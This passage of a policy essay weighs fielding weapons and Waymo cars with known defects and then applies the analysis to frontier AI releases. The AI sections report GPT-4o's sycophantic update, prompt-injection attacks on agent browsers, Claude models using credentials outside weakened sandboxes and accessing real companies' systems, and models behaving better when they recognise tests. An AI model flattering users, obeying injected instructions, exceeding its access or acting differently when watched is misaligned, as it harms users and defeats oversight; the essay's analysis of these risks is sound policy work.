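With the same numbers, if a repair takes a year, an army that withholds the weapon until it is repaired loses 84 more lives (12 × 7) than one that fields it and repairs it in the meantime. Fielding early could slow the repair, because engineers would also have to support the weapon in the field. But each extra month with the defect means 3 more deaths, so fielding would have to delay the repair by 28 months to cancel the gain. The case for waiting is therefore weak whenever *b* is well above *d* and engineers can repair weapons already in the field.

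### Patriot in 1991 and 2003

Nobody can fill in all four values for Patriot in either war.

| Value | 1991, clock error | 2003, aircraft mistaken for missiles |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Unknown; there is firm evidence of only a few destroyed warheads | Unknown; crews engaged nine missiles, which killed nobody |
| *d* | At least the 28 deaths at Dhahran, if a working Patriot would have stopped that Scud | 3 deaths in about a month |
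| *r* | Less than 0.4 percent for regular restarts | Small for launchers on standby; close to 1 for permission before each shot |
| *s* | Close to 1 for regular restarts | Lower than commanders expected for standby; close to 1 for permission |

The clock error caused harm by making Patriot miss. A defect of that kind can eliminate a weapon's benefit, but it cannot make the weapon worse than having none unless people take fewer precautions because they trust it. Even a severe clock error could therefore hardly have justified withdrawing Patriot on its own.

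Deciding whether to restart the computers was also easy, even without knowing how many Scuds Patriot was stopping. Restarts would have taken less than five of the 1,440 minutes in each day, so they were worth ordering if the clock error was reducing Patriot's protection by even half a percent. The officials needed only a rough guess at the ratio of *d* to *b*.

Keeping Patriot in the 2003 war was almost certainly right, although its defect killed three people on its own side and withdrawal was a serious option. Withdrawal would have been the better choice only if the nine Iraqi missiles would have killed fewer than three people without Patriot. Many Scuds in 1991 killed nobody, but the one at Dhahran killed 28, and one of the nine missiles in 2003 was heading toward an area with 4,000 soldiers.

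Choosing a restriction was much harder. Standby reduced protection only slightly but did not save Lieutenant White, and requiring permission for each shot nearly disarmed the batteries. Withdrawal is the most extreme restriction, with *r* and *s* both equal to 1, and the permission rule came close to it.

Patriot was hard to restrict because its benefit and its harm both came from firing at what the display showed as a missile. Crews had about a minute to decide, and the symbol looked the same whether it stood for a real missile or a friendly jet. A restriction works best when it separates the situations in which a weapon saves people from those in which it kills the wrong ones. Safe corridors for returning aircraft, which the Defense Science Board recommended, might have done this with little loss of missile defense, because ballistic missiles do not follow an aircraft's route home. But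 an enemy who learns of a restriction may exploit it. Enemy pilots who know where the defenders hold their fire will try to fly there, and *r* will rise.

### Waymo's cars in November 2026

Waymo's benefit and harm were easier to separate. Its cars sometimes drove into freeway lanes closed for construction, and in November 2026 California barred them from freeways but still allowed them on city streets.

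Waymo had known about the defect for months. Its own chronology appears in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. In April its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix six times. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo gave two possible reasons: the software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or it had failed to recognize the construction zone. The company restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It began installing new software on June 16 and started returning cars to freeways on June 25.

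The software did not end the problem. Waymo's cars had 11 more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's freeway ban took effect on November 11, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other cities to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also recalled all 4,488 cars in its fleet, although it had no repair ready, and kept them off freeways in the meantime.

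Taking Waymo's cars off every road would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for people driving in the same areas, so each million miles that human drivers took over would bring about three more. The cars also drive some miles empty between passengers, but they would need to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced to cancel this reduction in injury crashes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets after the bar.

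The 82 percent figure covers only city streets, so it can't show whether barring the cars from freeways was right. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. If its cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, the bar may cause some crashes by sending passengers back to those drivers. That could matter, since freeways account for 22 percent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

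California therefore acted without knowing *b* for freeway driving, and with no recorded injuries to include in *d*. The restriction was still reasonable, because a car at freeway speed can easily kill a construction worker, and the cars kept entering construction zones after a repair that should have stopped them. It also caused little inconvenience, since most passengers could take a slower route. Soldiers under missile attack have no such alternative, so commanders need better evidence before they accept a restriction that disarms a battery.

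### Estimates from people under pressure

The people who estimate *b* and *d* often want the weapon fielded, and their errors tend to favor it, as the Army's early claims about Patriot in the Gulf War did.

A good restriction helps protect against optimistic estimates. Suppose officials in the worked example have doubled the true benefit and halved the true harm, so that *b* is really 5 and *d* is 6. They expect unrestricted use to save 7 lives a month, but it actually causes a net loss of one life a month. Restricted use would still save 3.3 lives a month.

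The estimate of *s* can also be too optimistic. With the original values, the restriction is worth having only if it prevents more than a third of the accidental deaths. Commanders expected too much of the standby rule in 2003. They could have tested it by having a crew rehearse the order to bring launchers to ready.

Waymo also has an interest in its own numbers, but outsiders can check them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, almost the same as the company's figure. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68 percent overall but only 35 percent in San Francisco.

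One objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure, which makes the injury rate look better. Waymo has a good answer, which is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 percent. A harder problem is that the software keeps changing, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua. Most of the miles behind these figures came from older versions.

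IIHS also warned that federal data is too poor for continuous monitoring as fleets grow. Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, but other companies do not, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Researchers can at least compare Waymo's cars with billions of miles of human driving on the same streets. Weapons are harder to evaluate because nobody can repeat the same month of war with and without Patriot.

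### People who did not agree to the risk

The model counts every death equally. But a soldier near a Patriot battery accepts some danger from it in return for protection, while the 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655 had not accepted any risk from the Vincennes's air defenses and were not protected by them.

One response is to give more weight to deaths among people who neither chose the risk nor benefited from it. If each accidental death in the worked example counts four times, the score for unrestricted use falls from 7 to −2, while the score for restricted use falls from 8.4 to 6.6. The weight of four is arbitrary, and two honest officials could choose very different weights. They might still agree on the restriction, because the score for restricted use stays above zero until each accidental death counts 15 times.

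The objection to giving extra weight to harm to people who never agreed to the risk is that people left undefended when a weapon is withheld did not agree to that either. Families under Scud attack in 1991 had no say in Patriot's test schedule. So it matters whether the people exposed to the defect also benefit. Pedestrians who share city streets with Waymo's driverless cars apparently do, though they never chose to share them. The company calculates that its cars had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers would have had.

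No comparable evidence shows that construction workers on a closed freeway benefit. California's motor vehicle department cited their presence as a reason for the ban, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. People made the same kind of complaint about Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes one objection to "endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix."

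Reimer thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if companies want to expand. That may accurately predict what the public will accept, but it would be a harmful rule. Keeping a car that is five times safer than a human driver off the road until it is 50 times safer exposes passengers and pedestrians to the greater risk of human driving in the meantime.

### When a workaround replaces the repair

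A good restriction makes the repair less urgent. In the worked example, repairing an unrestricted weapon would save 3 lives a month. With the restriction in place, the same repair would save only 1.6, the difference between 10 and 8.4. A program office with a long list of defects might reasonably give this one lower priority.

By reducing deaths, a restriction can also reduce the pressure to repair the weapon, and a long enough delay can cancel the lives saved. Suppose that without a restriction, the deaths would force a repair within six months, after 18 people had died. With the restriction, the defect and the lost protection together cause 1.6 deaths a month, so the total passes 18 after just over 11 months if the weapon is still unrepaired. It is better to set a repair date when the restriction begins, and to name the official who must explain any delay, than to let people die to keep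 engineers motivated.

The crews and commanders who work under a restriction on a weapon usually cannot repair the defect, while the program office and the contractor can but lose little by waiting. Restrictions like those of 2003 still applied to Patriot in 2017. California's bar on Waymo's freeway service, by contrast, penalizes the company that has to make the repair, because Waymo loses those fares until it demonstrates that it has corrected the problem.

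Requiring a demonstration is wise because Waymo's June software update had also looked like a repair. Regulators have doubts about the company's school-bus repair too. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the federal regulator began examining that repair on November 6, 2026, because most of the reported incidents came after the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the new software. That does not prove the repair failed, since more cars were on the road and people may have been watching them more closely. But a commander about to lift a restriction on a weapon should ask for new trials of the repaired version, run by testers from outside the program that repaired it.

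## Frontier AI models released with known defects

Companies also release frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, with known defects. Most users are civilians, although the American military has used one of them, Claude, in targeting. A developer usually runs its model on its own servers and can change it within hours, whereas the Army had to fly cassettes to Dhahran. But a bad update can also reach every user within a day or two.

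### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

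According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions the model receives in every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

During training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

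Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call." The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the human testers.

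The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. People tend to reward agreeable answers, and OpenAI had already used their ratings to train the model, so a trial judged by their approval could repeat the same error.

The testers' unease is also easier to interpret in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, and a company that stopped for every vague complaint would release very little. A better criticism is that OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no launch test for it. Its knowledge of the failure was a prediction, the lowest grade, and a test might have raised that knowledge to the second grade before the launch.

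OpenAI had tests for some other defects, including hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but it had used them more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to block future releases over such problems, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to explain known limitations with each update.

### Prompt injection

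OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update by going back to a better version, but no developer has an earlier version that would fix prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, document or email, and an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as clicking buttons or sending mail) follows them when it reads the text. Fortune (2025) gives the examples of an agent sharing its user's emails or draining a bank account.

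The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* explains that the user's request and the hidden instructions both reach the model as text, and that language models cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones. The models have no equivalent of the encrypted reply that identifies a friendly aircraft.

OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025 with a known security weakness. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem," according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had hired people to attack the agent, trained it to ignore malicious instructions, and added systems to detect and block attacks. Stuckey also described a mode that kept the agent out of the user's accounts, and another that required the user to watch the agent work on sensitive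 sites.

Outside researchers soon demonstrated successful attacks. OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) classifies the weakness as an incident, but it counts the vulnerability itself as harm, so the entry is not evidence that anyone lost data.

Stuckey's candor was better than the Navy's silence about the SLQ-32. But warning users and relying on them to watch the agent are weak safeguards, for the reasons Hawley gave about Patriot crews. Users have to stay alert while the agent does routine work correctly, then recognize the one click that could do harm.

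OpenAI has since built an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses for engineers to patch. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that an agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its user. In one internal demonstration, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained Atlas against such attacks but still calls prompt injection a "long-term AI security challenge," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*.

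Some published attack success rates have become quite low. Attackers had a success rate of 0.41 percent against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09 percent against the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to an Anthropic test report cited by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). In December 2025 The Decoder reported that targeted attacks on Opus 4.5, a still older model, succeeded more than 30 percent of the time, but that figure may come from a different kind of test.

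An attacker can keep trying, however. If these are the rates for a single attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is:

- Opus 4.8: 1 − (1 − 0.0209)²⁰⁰ ≈ 99%
- Fable 5: 1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

Even if each attempt were five times less likely to work, a persistent attacker would still have a better than even chance of succeeding. A developer can lower that chance by noticing and blocking repeated attempts.

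The argument for releasing agents despite known defects is that the strictest restriction removes most of their value. For example, denying an agent access to a user's email prevents leaks but also stops it from answering messages. If the warnings are clear, users can decide whether to accept the risk of a leak, but they also make that decision for the people who wrote to them in confidence.

### Guessing

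Hallucination is another defect, and outside testers often publish a model's rate soon after its release. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests them with factual questions on a broad range of topics and lets them answer that they don't know. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A low rate is therefore technically possible, but the table shows the drawbacks it can have.

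| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% |

The percentage of wrong answers can be calculated from the other figures. Carbon, for example, missed 42 percent of the questions and guessed on 11 percent of those, which is about 5 percent of the total. The Opus row is an estimate that assumes the firm's overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. This formula reproduces both Gemini scores to within a point.

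If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, Carbon's net value is 58 − 5*c* and Opus's is 65 − 17*c*, so Carbon is the better choice whenever *c* is above about 0.6. Someone collecting ideas to check later might prefer Opus, but a nurse looking up a dose should prefer Carbon.

The defect can also grow between releases. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. That does not prove GPT-6.2 Astra gave more wrong answers than GPT-6 Astra, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess on.

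OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in upcoming releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the statement and complains that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. Altman was not talking specifically about guessing, but his answer is common in this industry. The company releases the current model and leaves the fix for the next one, which may be only a couple of months away.

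### Claude Mythos and the weakened sandbox

Anthropic has published rates for a more dangerous behavior, in which a model reaches outside its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment where developers test agents. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's results from tests in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June but reported these results in November 2026, when it released Mythos 5.2, so they do not establish that it knew the 39 percent figure in June.

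By November, Mythos 5 had done something similar outside a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking that ship with Anthropic's public models were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

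Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and later found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

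These incidents changed Anthropic's risk estimate more than its release schedule. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still argued that the expected harm from known misalignment (behavior its developers do not intend) was low. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The accompanying *System Card* (2026) raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low," citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

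Anthropic restricts use mainly by releasing the same model as two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone may use Fable, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Fable comes with classifiers, programs that screen requests and block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. When they block a request, an older Claude model answers it instead, with some loss of quality.

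The classifiers also block some harmless work. Anthropic accepted this in September, preferring a wide safety margin while it improved them. Pogorelec reports that in early tests, the classifiers blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1, and that the company says protection is just as strong.

This restriction mainly guards against people who would misuse the model. It does less about a model that exceeds its instructions, which could also happen during ordinary programming. For that problem, the drop from 39 to 3.1 percent is a real but partial repair. At 3.1 percent, a model that met 22 such openings would have about an even chance of using at least one:

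1 − 0.969²² ≈ 0.5

A well-built sandbox should offer far fewer openings than one that testers have weakened on purpose.

The 3.1 percent may also be too low if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that recognizing a test influenced a concrete choice in 43 percent of its behavioral audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behavior. The Aegis sea trials had a similar problem, because crews could work out where the targets would come from.

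A rough correction is to assume that the model also recognized 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them. Its rate in the others would be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4 percent. This is still far below 39 percent, so the improvement over Mythos 5 is probably real. But the audits were different tests, and Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

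### Testing time and rival releases

The clearest reports of shortened testing concern OpenAI. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had fit safety tests of the original GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that testers who once had months now sometimes had days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible for tests a computer can score, but automation would not have helped with GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for it, and only people came close to noticing it.

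Results can also change after users have started relying on them. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores after the launch and continued to change others. Customers who chose the model on its first day had to use the earlier numbers.

Anthropic's record on testing before release is mixed. When Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had done only a preliminary check with 38 difficult software tasks, which were too few and still too easy to establish the limit of the model's abilities. METR (2026) had recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 by September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, but it had tested an early version.

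Anthropic could review and edit the text of METR's November summary before METR approved it. The Pentagon has no such power over its test office's reports to Congress. METR disclosed this arrangement and was not paid for its work. Its evaluation measured how well the model could do AI research, so even a perfect evaluation would not have covered the sandbox behavior.

Competition gives developers a reason to hurry. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's general ranking on October 28, but by November 17 it had fallen behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If a lead lasts less than three weeks, a company that tests for an extra month can miss it entirely. This timing does not prove that any developer cut testing short.

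Some safety policies allow for the same pressure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic's model would add little risk in those circumstances.

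That reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get equally dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding another prevents little harm. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, because a company's agent is no safer when a rival's agent leaks its users' email. Even for misuse, two companies with such clauses could each cite the other to justify lowering their safeguards.

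### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government stopped two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, more abruptly than it had stopped any of the weapons. Anthropic suspended access to both on June 12, 2026, three days after their release, following an export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, reports that the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal and that the models returned on July 1.

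The government can therefore use export controls to take a model out of service quickly, even though a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. But these controls only restrict who may receive a technology. They do not require officials to identify a defect or a company to show that it has fixed one, as California required of Waymo before its cars could return to freeways.

The suspension was also blunt. For 19 days it removed the benefits of the two models along with the harm, even for people using Fable for ordinary programming, though customers could still use older models. Anthropic and the UK institute published their first accounts of Claude's unauthorized actions on July 30 and August 4, after both models had returned to service.

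## What the weapons record implies for AI release decisions

The weapons cases suggest better ways to decide whether an AI model should be in service than the abrupt suspension of June 2026. Whether those lessons carry over to AI depends on an argument from analogy:

1. Armed forces repeatedly fielded weapons with recorded defects, because the people deciding were under pressure and warnings reached them late, weakened or not at all.
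2. AI developers decide under similar conditions.
3. The differences between weapons and AI models do not make those conditions harmless.

If all this is true, developers will sometimes release defective models that they should have repaired or restricted first, and practices that would have helped with the weapons are worth trying. It is safe to say only that armed forces made this mistake several times, because accident files can't show how often it happens. The conclusion about AI developers therefore can't be stronger than "sometimes."

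### Do AI developers decide under similar conditions?

Rivalry puts pressure on both groups. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how competition for recruits can push companies the other way. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that recruits can see, but they can't easily see a defect that a company has decided not to fix.

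AI companies usually have a weaker justification for rushing than commanders do. Soldiers under Scud attack had no other defense, while a customer waiting another month for a new model can still use the old one. But delay harms people here too. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to speed up such cures. He also opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which is much closer to a commander's reason for rushing.

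The evidence is thinnest on whether warnings reach the person who decides. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom said the reason was their "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation." That is one side of a dispute, and it doesn't show that any warning failed to reach the decision-maker. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI knew of its testers' unease and released the model anyway. An AI company also has far fewer ranks for a warning to pass through than the US Army. The better-supported similarity is that warnings can be too vague to use. A warning that a model "felt" slightly off is about as hard to act on as one about "very long run times."

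Weapons and AI models are most alike in being tested under conditions that differ from real use. Aegis crews could work out where the test targets would come from, and some AI models recognize when they are being tested. *Machine Failing* cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defense systems need very different software settings for field tests and for real use. In a policy paper on military AI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. The gap between testing and use is probably wider for general-purpose models, because users bring a chatbot tasks that no tester thought of, whereas Patriot had to recognize only a few kinds of flying object.

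Developers and armed forces both rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. ARI warns that this becomes "rubber-stamping" when the person has too little time, and wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Five seconds looks far too short, given that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced. ARI would also exempt time-critical defensive weapons, which probably include Patriot. Extra time helps only if the supervisor has other information to check. Someone supervising an AI agent at home can take hours to decide, but has no training for the task and no headquarters to call.

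The conditions are therefore similar enough to take the comparison seriously, with the most doubt about lost warnings.

### What is different about an AI model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in hours. This is the best reason to tolerate more defects in models than in weapons, because a defect does harm only until somebody removes it. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but only after taking three days to see that something was wrong. Restoring an old model also can't undo harm already done, such as an agent leaking an email.

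Even a rare defect can harm many people when an AI system has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose a defect in an update seriously harms one user in a million each week. With 500 million weekly users, it would harm 500 people a week, or about 70 a day. If the developer first released the update to 1 percent of users for a week, the defect would harm about five people, but someone would still have to notice those five cases among five million users.

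A developer cannot quickly withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behavior. Anyone can then copy the model, run it and remove its safeguards. After the Lohatla accident, the South African army could inspect all 48 of its guns, but nobody has a list of everyone who holds a copy of a published model. Theft of the weights could have the same result. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. A defect that is tolerable in a model on the developer's servers may therefore be a good reason not to publish the weights.

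AI developers also have fewer people checking them. An armed service, a contractor and a test office divide the work on an American weapon, and even that did not stop the SLQ-32 from being fielded. An AI developer usually sets the requirement, builds the model, runs most of the tests, picks the release date and collects the revenue.

Some defects in AI models, like those in targeting software, do not come from a faulty line of code, which makes repairs harder to verify. Engineers could correct Patriot's clock arithmetic and know that the fix was right. A developer that retrains a model can usually show only that a failure has become rarer in tests, so it has to keep measuring how often the failure occurs after release.

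A developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so many small, visible defects are acceptable in such a model. Quick withdrawal gives little protection against harm that is hard to notice or impossible to undo, and the weapons cases are most relevant to harm of that kind.

*Machine Failing* recommends short development cycles with early feedback from users, but this lesson from the weapons cases applies poorly to AI releases. AI companies already work this way, and in the GPT-4o update, user feedback helped make the model more sycophantic because people like flattery, whereas Patriot's operators had no reason to prefer a display that misled them.

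### Five practices and the cases behind them

The person who approves a release should sign a written list of the model's open defects. The Navy kept the SLQ-32's many problems from the Pentagon, and a signed list would have forced an official to disclose them or put a false statement in writing. Each entry should give the failure rate, what triggers the failure and how bad the result could be. ARI proposes a similar document for AI systems the Pentagon buys. It would have a standard format, include known failure modes and be due before the contract is awarded. Developers already publish reports on many of their models' defects, so the signature would be the main addition.

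Patriot's 14 years of firing limits suggest that restrictions need an expiry date. On that date, the approver should have to show that new tests confirm the repair, renew the restriction in writing, or withdraw the feature. If the restriction simply lapsed, a defective system would return to unrestricted use. OpenAI could have put such a date on the mode that makes users watch its Atlas browser agent on sensitive sites.

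Testers should not report to the product team. The Army's own test agency judged the Sergeant York far more favorably than the independent DOT&E did. But DOT&E also wrote flattering reports in the 1980s despite its formal independence, so testers also need enough staff and time, and the right to publish their findings without the developer's edits.

Warnings need to reach the person who approves the release. In 2003 a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks, and nobody told the units in Kuwait. An employee or outside tester who finds a serious defect should be able to write directly to the approver, who should have to answer by a set date and have no power to punish the sender. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't send every complaint to one executive, so somebody will have to filter them and may miss an important one. A reasonable rule is to pass on any report that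 identifies a fault, its trigger and its likely result.

Inquiries should examine design as well as use. Fogarty's report on Vincennes largely left out design. After the McCain collision, the Navy's review, quoted in *Machine Failing*, described a tendency among designers "to add automation" without considering its effect on experienced operators. If an inquiry into Claude's unauthorized access to real companies' systems examined only the setup mistake, it would miss whatever in the models' training led them to keep going.

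These practices help most when someone knows about a danger but the person deciding doesn't, or can later claim not to have known. They help much less when people know about the danger and go ahead anyway, as reportedly happened with Minab and Lavender. Requiring a signature would have recorded those decisions but might not have changed them.

### Cost, delay and capture

The list, the expiry dates and the route for warnings cost little for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Independent testing costs more, and the burden could fall hardest on small firms. Some rules apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that such thresholds spare them. One possible reason is that large customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier. The fairest approach is to base the duties on what a model can do and how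 many people use it, and to check what small companies actually spend on compliance.

Delay is a more serious objection, since every week of testing also postpones the model's benefits. The loss depends on which step is delayed. A two-week check before each release makes every model two weeks late, but it need not slow the pace of new models if engineers train the next one in the meantime. A rule that bars a new model from helping to build its successor does slow the pace, as its supporters intend. Stanton reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of this kind, so at least one leading company considers the delay acceptable. An official should be able to waive the check in an emergency, such as an attack that only the new model can help stop, provided that the waiver is public and has an end date.

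Critics who worry about capture fear that large firms will shape the rules to suit themselves, making them either so heavy that they keep out competitors or too weak to bind anyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the industry's pace while Anthropic leads the race and prepares to sell shares. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would arguably make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

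The details support Hashim's concern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the draft, which would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Of the ten weapons cases compared earlier, only Vincennes and Minab clearly passed the 50-person threshold. Dhahran did too if at least 23 of the 98 wounded were seriously injured. Hardly any of these dangers would have looked imminent beforehand.

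Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected policies it had advocated openly since June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes beyond California and New York law by asking for regular risk reports and independent evaluators. There is a fair argument for a high threshold, because the June suspension showed how abruptly officials can act without one. But that threshold should apply only to emergency bans, and a regulator needs milder powers, such as ordering a restriction, for lesser dangers.

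According to *Machine Failing*, established defense contractors used their ties to politicians and officials to protect lucrative programs built on the waterfall model. Requirements for AI releases could be captured in a similar way. If they are written around the current practices of the largest AI companies, they could preserve those practices after better ones appear.

### The proposals of late 2026

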